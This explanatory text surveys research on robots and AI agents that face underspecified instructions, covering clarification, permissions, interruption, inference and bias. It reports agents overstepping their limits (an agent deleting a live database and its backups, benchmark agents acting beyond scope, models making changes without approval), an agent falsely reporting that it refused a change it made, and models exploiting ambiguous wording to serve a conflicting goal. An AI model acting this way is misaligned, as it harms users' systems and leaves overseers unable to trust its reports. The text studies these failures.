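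"Immediately" would also be a poor default, because the robot would wipe around people's plates. For engineers, "eventually" at least doesn't add a deadline that nobody asked for, and the two experts had a chance to correct it. A user at home would have no such review and might not realise that the robot had filled in the field. It would be safer for the robot to ask when the field is empty, or at least to tell the user what it assumed.

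### Asking before writing the formula

Language models can translate English into formulas without a template, but they tend to fill gaps without mentioning them. *ClarifySTL* (Fang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that asks about unclear requirements before translating them. The system writes in signal temporal logic, which adds clock times and measured values to the operators above. For example, $\mathbf{G}_{[0,30]}(x<0.5)$ means that $x$ stays below 0.5 for the next 30 seconds.

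ClarifySTL first looks for vagueness, which in Fang and colleagues' usage includes missing details. A small language model trained for this task checks whether a time, a number or a logical connection is missing or imprecise. If so, a larger model asks the user about it and adds the answer to the requirement, which the small model then checks again. Next, the system looks for ambiguity. If it finds any, it writes several possible formulas, translates them back into English and asks the user about the point where they differ.

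In Fang and colleagues' example, the requirement is that between 10 and 150 seconds, if signal $x_1$ exceeds 0.2, signal $x_2$ will decrease for the next 30 seconds. ClarifySTL asks how much $x_2$ should decrease, and the user answers 0.5. It then asks when the 30 seconds begin, and the user answers that they begin the first time $x_1$ exceeds 0.2. The final formula is

$$\mathbf{F}_{[10,150]}(x_1 > 0.2) \rightarrow \mathbf{G}_{[0,30]}(x_2 < 0.5).$$

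Both questions are sensible, but the formula doesn't match either answer. It requires $x_2$ to stay below 0.5, not to fall by 0.5. And by the paper's definitions, the 30 seconds run from the start of the whole period, even if $x_1$ doesn't exceed 0.2 until much later. A system can ask the right question and still translate the answer into the wrong formula, so the user needs some way to check the result.

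On average, though, ClarifySTL's formulas were more accurate than its rivals'. Fang and colleagues tested it on two collections of requirements, DeepSTL and STL-DivEn, and measured how much of each formula matched the reference version symbol by symbol. KGST was the most accurate system that didn't ask questions.

| System | DeepSTL | STL-DivEn |
|---|---|---|
| KGST, no questions | 52.8% | 57.2% |
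| Claude 4 Sonnet, no questions | 40.1% | 55.4% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, with questions | 45.7% | 54.7% |
| ClarifySTL | 67.1% | 70.7% |

A formula can be written differently from the reference and still mean the same thing, so the researchers also compared the two on simulated signals. ClarifySTL's formulas agreed with the reference on 82.7% of the signals for DeepSTL and 84.9% for STL-DivEn, compared with 70.3% and 73.6% for KGST's.

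Asking questions did not always help. Fang and colleagues had five general-purpose language models, now old, find the problems and write the questions without special training. All five became more accurate on DeepSTL but slightly less accurate on STL-DivEn. In a separate test, these models correctly judged whether a requirement was vague only 51% to 68% of the time, compared with 79% for three computer science students and 91% for ClarifySTL's trained detector. The detector had an advantage because most of its training examples were made the same way as the test examples, by having a language model remove or blur details in clear requirements.

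Replacing either of ClarifySTL's detectors with a general-purpose model reduced its accuracy on DeepSTL to 57% or 59%. Replacing either of its question writers reduced accuracy less, to 61% or 62%, but raised the average number of rounds per requirement from 3.7 to at least 6. The ten people who answered the questions had at least three years' experience with signal temporal logic, and clarified requirements written by other people or programs. A user who wants the counters wiped knows more than they did about the intended result, but would probably have less patience for 3.7 rounds of questions.

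### What "stop" means during the work

A user who sets the conditions carefully in advance may still want to interrupt the task. *Making Sense of Stop* (2021) analyses 132 uses of "stop" by operators directing a robot through an unfamiliar building. The recordings come from a collection that *SCOUT* (2024) describes in full. The operators saw a map that updated as the robot moved, and still pictures they requested. They believed the robot was autonomous, but one experimenter was interpreting their orders and another was driving it with a joystick.

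In 38 cases, "stop" was part of the original instruction, as in an order to go to the end of the hallway and stop at the wall, where the robot would have stopped anyway. In nine, it was part of the answer to a clarification question, and seven of those answers gave the stopping point the robot had asked for. When the robot asked one operator how far forward to go, the operator replied, "until I tell you to stop." That works as a stop condition, but the user has to keep watching.

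Operators used the word "stop" 71 times while the robot was carrying out an order. In 59 of these cases, nothing appeared to have gone wrong, and often the operator had noticed something more interesting. One operator interrupted a full turn to send the robot towards a red bucket that had appeared in a picture. In the other 12 cases, the operator went on to correct the earlier order or try a different one. For example, one operator told the robot to go straight for five feet, then stopped it and told it to go east for five feet instead. The remaining 14 uses came when the robot had already finished. The researchers had to infer what people meant from what they said next, and they describe their counts as rough.

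"Stop" might mean that the robot should abandon the task, pause and resume later, continue with a correction, or avoid doing the same thing again. The researchers recommend that a robot interrupted partway through an order should compare the next instruction with the one it was following, and combine the two if the new one looks like a correction.

When a user says "stop", a robot wiping a counter can safely lift its cloth first and find out why afterwards. A robot pouring coffee has to turn the pot upright, because the coffee will keep flowing if the robot freezes with the pot tilted. The robot also shouldn't assume that "stop" means the amount is right. If the user called out at a quarter of a glass because the glass was cracked, a robot that learns thresholds from "stop" would record that amount as enough.

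## Where, when and on what the machine may act

A robot told to wipe the kitchen counters could leave them spotless but throw away the pile of post, use bleach on the marble, or wake the household at six in the morning. Each of these breaks a limit on the permitted context. If the user never stated that limit, the robot's final check will still pass, because it covers only crumbs and stains. Users usually notice a gap in the completion criterion because the counters are still dirty, but they may not notice a gap in the permissions until they look for a letter that the robot threw away.

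In temporal logic, a completion criterion $c$ has the form $\mathbf{F}\,c$ because it only has to hold at some point, while a permission $p$ has the form $\mathbf{G}\,p$ because it has to hold at every step. A robot that stops wiping too early can finish later, but it can't undo using bleach without permission. In *AM-Bench*, software agents that weren't told about a constraint similarly tended to finish the task but violate the constraint.

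Permissions are also harder to list than completion criteria. Wiping the counters has one or two completion criteria, but a robot could disturb hundreds of objects while doing it. Few users would go through every object, so the robot has to work out which ones are worth asking about.

### Asking what the robot may change

*Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) describes a planning method for a robot that can ask its user what it may change. The robot sorts the features of its surroundings, such as whether a carpet is clean or a door is open, into those it may change, those it must not change, and those nobody has told it about. It leaves the unknown features alone until the user says it may change them, so if its model of the world is right, a badly chosen question can waste time but can't lead to a forbidden change.

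In one example, a robot has to turn off a switch in an office. The quickest route crosses a clean carpet. The next two quickest routes go through a doorway and require the robot to move one of two boxes and open a second door. A longer route goes around the boxes but still requires opening that door. The office also contains a third box and a third door.

The robot first plans as if it were allowed to change anything, and finds that its best route dirties the carpet. It then plans again with the carpet off limits, notes what the new route would change, and repeats this with other combinations of features off limits until no new features turn up. The robot has no reason to ask about the third box or the third door, which never turn up because no set of answers would make its best route disturb them.

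Next, the robot has to choose its question. Zhang and colleagues assume that it may interrupt the user only once and ask about a limited number of features. Let $T(q,c)$ be the time the task takes if the robot asks question $q$ and the user would in fact allow the set of changes $c$. The *regret* of a question is the extra time the task takes compared with the best question the robot could have asked. The robot picks the question whose largest possible regret is smallest:

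$$\min_q\ \max_c\ \Big[\,T(q,c) - \min_{q'} T(q',c)\Big].$$

Suppose a delivery takes 10 minutes if the robot crosses a rug, 12 if it moves some papers, and 20 if it touches neither. It can ask about the rug or the papers, but not both.

| What the user would allow | Time if it asks about the rug | Time if it asks about the papers | Regret of asking about the rug | Regret of asking about the papers |
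|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 10 | 12 | 0 | 2 |
| Only crossing the rug | 10 | 20 | 0 | 10 |
| Only moving the papers | 20 | 12 | 8 | 0 |
| Neither | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |

The robot could lose up to 8 minutes by asking about the rug and up to 10 by asking about the papers, so it asks about the rug.

Minimising the largest regret ignores how likely each answer is. If the user is 50% likely to allow the robot on the rug but 90% likely to let it move the papers, the delivery takes 15 minutes on average when the robot asks about the rug and 12.8 minutes when it asks about the papers. The rule therefore makes most sense for a robot that is new to the household and has no idea what the user minds.

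Comparing every possible question soon becomes slow, so most of the paper is about finding the best one faster. Zhang and colleagues ran 1,500 simulated trials on a six-by-six grid with ten carpets. Their algorithm always found a question as good as the best one from an exhaustive search. A simpler method picks one route at a time and adds to the question everything that route would change. In one comparison, the algorithm's advantage over this method was largest when the robot could ask about four of ten relevant features.

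Real permissions often come with conditions. A user may not mind an open door as long as the robot closes it afterwards, so "May I open this door?" and "May I leave it open?" are different questions. When Zhang and colleagues added doors of this kind, their algorithm asked whether the robot was allowed to open the door at all and whether it was allowed to dirty the carpet. It didn't ask about leaving the door open, because closing it took only one extra step.

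Sometimes every plan requires a permission that the robot doesn't have. In *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020), the robot asks about one feature at a time until it finds a safe plan or proves that none exists. It tries to ask as few questions as possible, using an estimate of how likely the user is to let it change each feature.

Suppose both routes to a room cross the rug. One also requires moving the papers, and the other requires opening a door. The user is 50% likely to allow crossing the rug and 60% likely to allow each of the other two actions. A robot that starts with the action most likely to get a yes would ask about the papers or the door, and would need 2.24 questions on average. Starting with the rug takes 1.7 on average, because a "no" rules out both routes.

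To find such questions, the robot gives each feature $i$ a score:

$$\text{score}(i) = p_i\,\frac{b_i}{B} + (1-p_i)\,\frac{r_i}{R}.$$

Here $p_i$ is the chance that the user allows a change to feature $i$, $R$ is the number of routes, and $r_i$ is the number that need that change. $B$ is the number of *blocking sets*, and $b_i$ is the number that include feature $i$. A blocking set is a group of changes that would close every route if the user forbade them all, but would leave a route open if the user allowed any one of them. In this example, one set contains only the rug and the other contains the papers and the door. The rug scores $0.5 \times \tfrac{1}{2} + 0.5 \times \tfrac{2}{2} = 0.75$, while the papers and the door each score 0.5.

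Asking first about the highest-scoring change can take more questions than necessary. If the user is 90% likely to allow the robot on the rug but only 10% likely to allow each of the other two changes, the rug scores highest, and asking about it first takes 2.71 questions on average. Asking about the papers and the door first takes 2.09, because the robot can stop asking if the user refuses both. A second, slower rule estimates how many questions remain after each possible answer, and gets this case right. In simulated rooms with 10 to 14 carpets, both rules came close to the smallest possible number of questions.

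Neither study involved real users. Both gave the robot a complete model of what its actions would change and a list of features that the user was assumed to understand. A robot with no information about what bleach does to marble would never ask about it. The studies also treated each permission as independent, although someone who minds a dirty rug in the hall probably minds one in the bedroom too.

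### When software agents overstep

When instructions do not say whether an action is allowed, the robots in these studies assume it is not. Software agents with access to a company's servers often guess instead. In a 2026 incident, an agent was reportedly working on a task in the test environment of a company called PocketOS, but its instructions did not confine it there. It deleted the company's live database and the backups, which disrupted the car-rental businesses that relied on them.

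*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites this case as a reason for UnderSpecBench, a test of agents that maintain software and the servers it runs on. The test has 69 basic tasks, such as deleting old branches of code or undoing a release. For each task, the researchers wrote one fully explicit instruction and derived 31 others from it, making 2,208 in total. They varied how clearly the instruction stated the action, how precisely it identified the target, and whether a mistake would stay contained or affect other people. The environment and the correct action stayed the same for all versions of a task.

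The agents didn't need approval for each command. Afterwards, a program compared the system's final state with its initial state. It recorded a *wrong target* if the agent had changed something it shouldn't have touched, and *over-scope* if the agent had done something broader or more destructive than the task needed. A run counted as safe only if the agent did the right thing and nothing more. A language model classified the runs in which the agent didn't act.

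| Agent and model | Safe success | Wrong target or over-scope | Asked a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode with Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.8% | 27.9% | 38.3% |
| OpenCode with Codex-5.1-mini | 25.3% | 32.2% | 10.5% |
| OpenCode with DeepSeek-v4 | 36.8% | 46.3% | 1.7% |
| Claude Code with Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.4% | 27.0% | 44.5% |
| Codex with Codex-5.1-mini | 15.5% | 32.6% | 31.8% |

All five agents overstepped more often than they succeeded safely. In the runs where they acted at all, they crossed at least one boundary 55.8% to 67.8% of the time. DeepSeek-v4 had the most safe successes and the most violations, mainly because it acted in 83% of its runs. A test that counted only completed tasks would probably have ranked it first.

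How precisely the instruction named the target mattered most. When it named the target exactly, 67.9% of the runs in which an agent acted were safe successes. When it used a phrase that fitted several objects, such as "the old one", only 8.6% were, because no agent could have known which object the user meant. The agents' failure was to act on between 36% and 81% of these ambiguous instructions when they could have asked. Even with an exact target, 31.4% of the runs in which they acted went beyond the necessary scope, so naming the object doesn't settle how much the agent may do to it.

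The possible damage hardly affected the agents' behaviour. They acted in 65.5% of runs when a mistake would have stayed contained and in 64.0% when it would have affected a shared or live system. They asked more questions as the target became less clear, but not noticeably more as the possible damage grew. Ji and colleagues suggest that an unclear target gives an agent something definite to ask about, whereas a warning that the system is live does not. A robot may have the same trouble with a valuable vase, because the risk of breaking it doesn't suggest a specific question.

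The software around the model also affected how often it asked. Codex-5.1-mini asked a question in 31.8% of runs inside Codex but only 10.5% inside OpenCode, where it more often stopped after analysing the problem or describing a plan. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex gives the model an explicit tool for asking the user, though they didn't test this.

Requiring approval for every command would catch some of these mistakes, but Ji and colleagues cite an Anthropic report that users of Claude Code approve 93% of its requests. Many of those commands are presumably harmless. Still, someone who has approved the last twenty may not read the next one closely.

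UnderSpecBench credits only one correct action per task, so it may penalise reasonable alternatives. The models tested are smaller or older than the best available at the end of 2026, which may do better. The benchmark varies what the agent may act on and how far it may go, but not when it may act. For example, it would not cover an instruction to restart a server that leaves out the fact that customers are using it until midnight.

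### Why a clean test run proves little

Developers often test an agent on a task once and pass it if nothing goes wrong. In *No Task Fails Every Time*, Khurdi (2026) shows how easily a single test can miss a violation. Khurdi ran nine models 2,128 times in total in a simulated company, where they handled customer-service and IT records. An irreversible change outside the authorised scope counted as *damage*. An agent that did its job badly but stayed within that scope failed the task without causing damage.

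"Irreversible" covers two kinds of change. Some can't be undone with the agent's tools, such as deleting a record or sending a message. Others could technically be reversed, but the agent has already bypassed an approval or changed a record it should not have changed. In one run, an agent reassigned 189 cases outside its task.

In the main task, a change needed a committee's approval, so the agent should have stopped and waited. Seven models made unauthorised changes in at least one run of this task. Llama 3.3 70B did so in 12 of 16 runs, and Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable model in the study, in 5 of 32. But no model caused damage in every run of any task.

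If an agent causes damage in a fraction $p$ of runs, the chance that $k$ independent runs all look clean is

$$(1-p)^k.$$

For Claude Opus 4.6 on this task, $p$ is about 0.16, so a single run would miss the problem 84% of the time, and four runs in a row would all miss it about half the time. A tester would need about 18 runs to bring the chance of seeing no damage below 5%.

Across the 13 combinations of model and task that produced damage during development, testing with a single run would have missed the damage 80% of the time on average. Among the models Khurdi held back for the final test, the figure was 57.5%, but only five combinations produced damage, fewer than the eight Khurdi had set in advance as the minimum for a reliable estimate. The tasks were also designed to cause damage in some runs and not others. The study therefore shows that a test can miss occasional violations, but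 not how common they are in ordinary work.

A tester also has to look in the right place. On the approval task, the models kept for the final test caused damage in 20 runs, but the simulated company's built-in program for checking success scored 18 of those runs as successes. The program checked only whether the agent had reopened an incident and left the status of the change alone, while the agents had altered descriptions, notes and plans instead. A robot that checks only the counters would likewise fail to notice the missing post.

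The agent's own report can also be wrong. In all 12 of its damaging runs, Llama 3.3 70B reported that it had refused to make the change it had just made. Catching this requires comparing everything before and after the run. That is feasible for a database but much harder in a kitchen, where the robot would need a record of every object and of which ones the family had moved.

### Limits fixed before work starts

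Some rules require people to set a machine's limits in advance instead of relying on the machine to detect a missing limit. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027. Under it, if a machine operates with some autonomy and its behaviour can change after it leaves the factory, its control system must not make it act "beyond its defined task and movement space."

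The regulation also restricts when a machine may start. In general, it may start, or restart after a stop, only when someone deliberately operates a control meant for that purpose. A machine in automatic mode may start or restart without anyone's intervention if this doesn't create a hazard. A factory robot could therefore start when a part arrives, if nobody could be hurt.

A user's answers can't always widen these limits. The manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions during its risk assessment, and neither the operator nor the machine's learning may change settings in a way that could create a hazard. If a user told a robot covered by the regulation to keep working while a child was within reach, its safety system would have to override that instruction. Where relevant, the machine must also be able to tell its operators what it is going to do and why, which gives them a chance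 to object before it acts.

These rules are about health and safety, so they offer little help with the marble or the post. The regulation doesn't specify how narrowly the manufacturer must define a "defined task", which could mean wiping one counter or cleaning anything in the building. It also excludes many household appliances that other European laws cover, and a home robot that wipes counters may well be one of them.

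An amendment of July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, requires the European Commission to add requirements for high-risk AI systems to the machinery rules, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. The amendment doesn't change the provisions on task space or starting, or delay the machinery regulation as a whole. In July 2026, EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows workplace safety, still expected that regulation to take effect in January 2027.

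The Machinery Regulation excludes machines built for military purposes. In the United States, the January 2023 version of Defense Department Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed to complete an engagement within a time frame and geographic area that match the intentions of the commander and operator. A weapon that can't do so must end the engagement or get further input from the operator before continuing.

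This rule is more complete than the ones most household robots have. It sets limits of time and place, and it covers what happens when the machine reaches one. A home robot could do the same. If it hasn't finished the counters by the time the family wants to cook, it would stop or ask for another ten minutes instead of carrying on.

### Questions that suggest willingness

When a permission is missing, asking is usually safer than guessing, but if the order is improper, even a question can do harm. Suppose someone tells a robot to punch "the student" and it asks whether they mean Alice or Bob. Even if the robot has a firm rule against punching anyone, its question suggests that it would punch one of them. If it then refuses to punch Alice, it still hasn't ruled out punching Bob.

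In a series of studies in 2018 and 2019, Jackson and Williams had people observe a robot asking for clarification of an immoral order of this kind. Afterwards, the observers believed more strongly that the robot would consider the action acceptable, and they also considered it more acceptable themselves.

The problem comes from the order in which the robot does things. Many systems ask as soon as they find that a word could refer to several objects, and check whether the action is allowed only after the user has answered. Jackson and Williams (2020), in *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests*, reverse this. Their robot simulates every reading of the order first, and rejects those that are forbidden or impossible. What it does next depends on how many readings are left:

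- If several are left, it asks the user to choose among those only.
- If one is left, it announces that it assumes the user meant this one, and starts.
- If none is left, it explains why it can't carry out any of them.

In one example, a robot is allowed to fetch a plastic vase but not a fragile one. When told to get "the vase", it replies that it assumes the user means the plastic one, explains that it can't fetch the other, and sets off. This saves a question, but the robot may be wrong, since there could be a third vase it can't see. Where a wrong assumption would have serious consequences, Jackson and Williams suggest that the robot wait for the user to confirm it.

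In a test of the method, 80 people each watched one of two videos. In both, a man alone in an office tells a robot to steal the cash box for him, but there are two cash boxes. In one video, the robot asks whether he means the green one or the red one. In the other, it replies that it can't steal either because stealing is forbidden.

People who saw the refusal rated the robot as more intelligent and its reply as more appropriate. They were also less likely to think the robot would find the theft acceptable. The evidence for each difference was very strong, with Bayes factors from about 800 to 13,000. A Bayes factor measures how much better the data fit the hypothesis of a difference than the hypothesis of no difference. People who saw the refusal also considered the theft less acceptable themselves, though the evidence for this was weaker but still substantial, with a Bayes factor of 18.7.

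The experiment compared a question with a refusal and had no control group that saw neither, so it can't show whether the question weakened people's objection to stealing or the refusal strengthened it. Jackson and Williams leave this open. The participants also watched someone else give the order, because the researchers thought it unethical to make them give an immoral one themselves.

The method works only if the robot already has the relevant rule. If nobody has told it that bleach is forbidden on marble, both bottles under the sink will pass its check, and it will ask which one to use. A user who assumes the robot offers only safe choices might well pick the bleach.

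## Filling the gap by inference

People who have shared a kitchen for years can usually wipe the counters to each other's standard without discussing it. They remember which of them dislikes streaks and that nobody minds if the toaster moves. A robot that could do the same might be more useful than one that asks good questions, because the user could give the order and leave.

Inference has advantages besides saving the user's time. Users who have no standard in mind may make one up when asked, so what they did last week could be a better guide to what they will accept than their answer. Many wrong guesses are also easy to fix. If the robot leaves streaks, for example, the user can tell it to clean again.

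A robot can sometimes do well without any instruction. In *Proactive Robot Assistance via Event-Driven Reasoning over State Changes*, Liu, Su and colleagues (2026) had a robot arm watch a person move objects on a table. Once the scene had settled, a vision-language model compared pictures from before and after the change and decided whether to help and how. Depending on the task, the robot had to complete a sum with numbered blocks, sort the last item onto the fruit mat or the vegetable mat, or move a potato to the cutting board after the person brought out a peeler.

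Without instructions, the robot responded appropriately in 95.0% of 120 trials. It acted correctly by itself in 87.5% and after briefly asking which object to move in 7.5%. It responded appropriately in 95.8% of trials with an explicit instruction for each task, and in 90.8% with only a broad goal, such as helping to organise the table. Neither result was statistically significantly different from the result without instructions.

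Instructions also caused mistakes. When Liu and colleagues tested different wordings, an instruction to match "the same kind of item" made the robot wait unnecessarily in 28 of 60 trials, because it often took the phrase to mean an identical object. Changing the phrase to "same category" reduced this to 6. A system can misread the answer to a clarification question too, as ClarifySTL did.

### From a prior to a guess

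A robot that infers a user's standard starts with a *prior*, an estimate of how likely each possible standard is before it knows anything about this user. It then updates the prior with evidence, using Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{standard} \mid \text{evidence}) \propto P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{standard})\,P(\text{standard}).$$

Suppose the robot removed only the crumbs last Saturday, and the user then went over the counters with a cloth. With some invented numbers, the update looks like this:

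| User's standard | Prior | Chance of wiping again, given this standard | After the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| No crumbs | 60% | 10% | 17% |
| No crumbs or stains | 30% | 70% | 60% |
| Disinfected as well | 10% | 80% | 23% |

One observation changes the robot's best guess from the first standard to the second, but that guess still has a 40% chance of being wrong. The robot also can't infer a standard that isn't on its list, however long it watches.

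Designers used to write such priors themselves or estimate them from other users' choices. Many systems now rely on a language model's common sense instead.

### Working out what "stay away" means

Demonstrations are another kind of evidence, but they are often ambiguous. If someone guides a robot arm carrying a mug along a curve past a laptop, they may want it to avoid the laptop, stay near the person receiving the mug, or move in curves. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) combines demonstrations with spoken or written instructions to narrow down the possibilities. IRL stands for *inverse reinforcement learning*, which takes what a person did and infers a *reward*, a score that would explain why they did it.

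Their system uses language models in two ways, first to clarify a vague instruction such as "Stay away". A model receives the instruction, the demonstrated path, and the shortest path between the same two points. If the demonstrated path rises away from the table and the shortest one doesn't, the model can rewrite the instruction as "Stay away from the table". If several interpretations fit, it can return more than one.

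The second is to mark which parts of the scene matter. The robot describes each moment with 19 numbers, which cover the position and rotation of its gripper and the positions of the table, the laptop and the person. For each number $j$, the model sets $m_j$ to 1 if it is relevant to the instruction and 0 if it isn't. Training then adds a penalty:

$$\sum_s \sum_j (1-m_j)\,\big|\,r(s^{(j)} \mid \ell) - r(s \mid \ell)\,\big|.$$

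Here $r(s \mid \ell)$ is the reward for scene $s$ under instruction $\ell$, and $s^{(j)}$ is the same scene with number $j$ randomly altered. If the instruction is about the laptop, a penalty applies when changing only the person's position changes the reward. Deleting the irrelevant numbers would be simpler, but then a single marking error could remove something the robot needs. In the tests, deletion worked poorly when a language model did the marking.

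Hwang and colleagues compared Masked IRL with an earlier method that gives the reward model the instruction without marking anything. The earlier method needed 4.7 times as many demonstrations on average to perform about as well. Masked IRL outperformed earlier methods of its kind by up to 15%.

The vague instructions could refer to any of six preferences: staying close to or far from the table, the laptop or the person. Some instructions left out the object ("Stay close") and others left out the relation ("Table"). The language model's suggestions included the right meaning 76.4% of the time. A random guess would be right a third of the time for "Stay close" and half the time for "Table", so the demonstrations clearly helped, but nearly a quarter of the clarifications were still wrong. The study didn't compare this method with asking the person a question such as "Close to what?" when an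 instruction was vague.

The tests on a physical arm used 1,200 demonstrations by two experts, covering 50 preferences. The system used its learned reward to choose among recorded motions. On average, the gap between its choice and the best available motion was 44.8% smaller than the earlier method's, or 59.4% smaller when the researchers supplied perfect markings. These tests did not include the step that clarifies vague instructions, and none of the preferences concerned when a task is finished.

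### Extending one caution to other objects

A user who corrects a robot once probably wants it to apply the correction more widely. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) presents FLEX, a system from MIT and New York University that tries to do this. Suppose a robot is carrying coffee and the user says, "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" FLEX adds distance to the laptop to its list of features, extends that feature to all electronics, and drops features that seem irrelevant, such as distance to a wooden bowl.

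FLEX treats the correction as evidence about the features the user cares about. If $\Phi$ is the robot's current list, $\Phi^*$ the user's, and $\ell$ the correction, then

$$P(\Phi^* \mid \Phi, \ell) \propto P(\ell \mid \Phi^*, \Phi)\,P(\Phi^* \mid \Phi).$$

The researchers treat every list as equally likely beforehand. FLEX has a language model propose a list that would explain the correction, rather than calculating each list's probability. In practice, the model's common sense therefore serves as the prior.

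In simulated navigation, the researchers scored routes from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. When the robot only needed to extend a caution to similar objects, FLEX scored 0.91, compared with 0.59 for a method that could only add features. Twelve people then corrected a simulated robot arm in their own words. They rated FLEX significantly better than the other method at performing the task, understanding what they meant and avoiding unintended consequences.

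However, the researchers had decided in advance that the robot should avoid all electronics, and they showed participants how it should move. The study therefore shows that FLEX can recover this rule from people's corrections, but not that people who mention a laptop usually mean all electronics. The researchers acknowledge that a language model's common sense fails for personal or counterintuitive preferences. If the robot applies a caution too broadly, it may only take a longer route. Wrongly dropping a caution is riskier, because the robot would stop taking care around the wooden bowl even if it had been a grandmother's.

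FLEX uses an instruction to infer which features matter, but not how much they matter. For example, it ignores "even further" in "Stay *even further* away from the laptop" and learns from demonstrations how strongly to avoid the laptop.

### Acting when nothing needs doing

The tabletop robot did well partly because nearly every trial in its main test had one right action. Liu and colleagues also ran 60 trials in which the robot should have waited, either because none of the blocks completed the sum or because the person brought out a scoop that didn't work for any of the ingredients. The robot moved something anyway in 23.3% of these trials.

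With a broad goal it did so in 40.0%, and with explicit instructions in 50.0%. An order to complete a sum implies that it can be completed, which may have encouraged the robot to try. The system's design probably also contributed. If the model's reasoning names the same object three times in a row, the software locks in that choice and removes the option to wait.

This could be a serious problem at home, where most of what people do doesn't call for help. Suppose someone moves things around a kitchen 100 times in an evening and would welcome help on 10 of those occasions. At the rates in the study, the robot would respond appropriately on 9 or 10 of them and interfere on 21 of the other 90. It would probably interfere less often in a real home, because the researchers made the trials where the robot should wait resemble the ones where help was needed. But a robot that starts work without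 being asked still has to be very good at recognising when to do nothing.

### Guessing from who the user is

A robot that is new to a household has no past choices to learn from, so it might guess from whatever it knows about the owner. In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when that knowledge includes the owner's identity. One prompt described a household cleaning robot that had to decide whether its owner wanted the house very clean, moderately clean or acceptable. Another described an office cleaning robot that had to predict whether a room was clean, acceptable or dirty. Both prompts described the person only by a label for gender, ethnicity, nationality, religion, disability or age.

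Both prompts build on work by Hess and colleagues on cleaning robots. For the robot vacuum that cleans until the dirt is down to a set limit, the guess from the first prompt would set that limit, and the guess from the second would be the starting estimate of the dirt. A biased guess could therefore change how long the robot cleans.

The researchers tested GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B, both now obsolete, by recording the probability each model gave to each answer. GPT-3.5 rarely predicted a dirty room, but it gave "dirty" a probability of at least 80% when the occupant was described as a child, a teenager, "young", a person with ADHD or a "gypsy". It did not do so for "Romani", which refers to the same people. Many Romani people consider "gypsy" a slur, and the model's prediction reflected the word's associations rather than how these people keep their rooms. Mistral 7B gave "dirty" a probability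 above 50% for only one label, "Black".

Mistral's guesses about how clean people *wanted* their homes varied less across labels. The researchers measured how evenly the least favourable answer was spread across labels, where 100% is perfectly even. Mistral scored 90% to 98% on this prompt, depending on the type of label. For dirty rooms, it scored only 67% across age labels. GPT-3.5's answers were far from even on every task.

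Even an accurate prior about a group can be a poor guide to an individual. Suppose 60% of older owners and 40% of younger ones want stains scrubbed off. A robot that follows the majority in each age group will be wrong about 40% of the people in both. Azeem and colleagues point out that needs also vary within groups. Some blind people, for example, arrange their belongings carefully, so a robot that moves those belongings while cleaning could make them hard to find.

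Nobody seems to have repeated the cleanliness prompts with current models, but related tests suggest that the problem persists. *Encoding Inequity* (Korpan, 2025) found that when GPT-4o described a caregiving robot for people with 138 different labels, its descriptions were less positive for disabled people. *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* (Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on descriptions of pedestrians about to cross. A small Qwen-3 model chose to stop 92% of the time when the description didn't mention gender, but only 61% of the time when it called the pedestrian female. GPT-4o's decisions hardly varied with gender.

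*A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (Alexander, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of recent models. The researchers had GPT-5.4 make everyday decisions as people of different races, genders and political views, with 20 distinct characters in each group. They found 506 scenarios in which the groups chose differently. For example, only 25% of the "very conservative" characters completed the census online, while all the others did. When the researchers repeated 306 of the scenarios with Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-Max, the groups differed in the same direction in more than 90% of cases.

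The researchers deliberately searched for scenarios with such differences, so the results don't show how common they are. Playing a character is also different from guessing what a real user wants. But in almost half the scenarios, every character in at least one group made the same choice. A robot with a prior like this would treat everyone in a group as if they had the same preferences.

Human reviewers might not catch the problem. Alexander and colleagues asked 500 people which of these differences most needed review, and some people dismissed a difference as realistic if it matched their own stereotypes. The user is even less able to notice, because someone whose room gets a quick clean sees only the result and can't tell that the robot would have cleaned a neighbour's room more thoroughly.

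### Guesses that suit the machine

A robot may also understand what the user wants and still choose a different reading. In *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025) told language models to keep as many objects, such as gold rings, as possible while complying with the user's requests. The user then asked for "some". Giving one ring technically complies, but people who ask for some rings almost always want more than one.

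Llama-3.1-70B gave away a single object in 318 of 480 trials, and Gemini-2.0-Flash also took the self-serving reading. Both did so even when they had 10,000 objects to give, and the object's price made little difference. They had not misunderstood the request, because in a separate test both models always answered correctly that the user wanted more than one object. Claude-3.7-Sonnet, the Qwen 2.5 models and the Qwen models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning tended to give more than one.

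Claude-3.7-Sonnet read "some" generously, but it could still exploit a different ambiguity. Some instructions contained both "and" and "or", so their meaning depended on how the reader grouped the conditions. In a tax problem, for instance, one grouping might give a rate of 10% and the other 30%. Claude-3.7-Sonnet and Qwen-2.5-72B were more likely than the other models to switch between groupings to get the better outcome.

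All these models are now old, and Choi and colleagues deliberately gave them a goal that conflicted with the user's. But home robots can easily have conflicting goals too. A robot told to save its battery or use as little cleaning fluid as possible has a reason to decide that the counters are already clean enough. The robot needs a completion criterion that the user has set or can at least see, because knowing more about what users want would not solve this problem.

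### Which gaps a robot can guess

Whether a guess is reasonable depends on how much users agree on the answer, and on whether someone can notice and undo a mistake. A guess can do well on one and badly on the other, as with some of the gaps in the instruction to wipe the counters. The answers in the table are judgements about typical households, not measurements.

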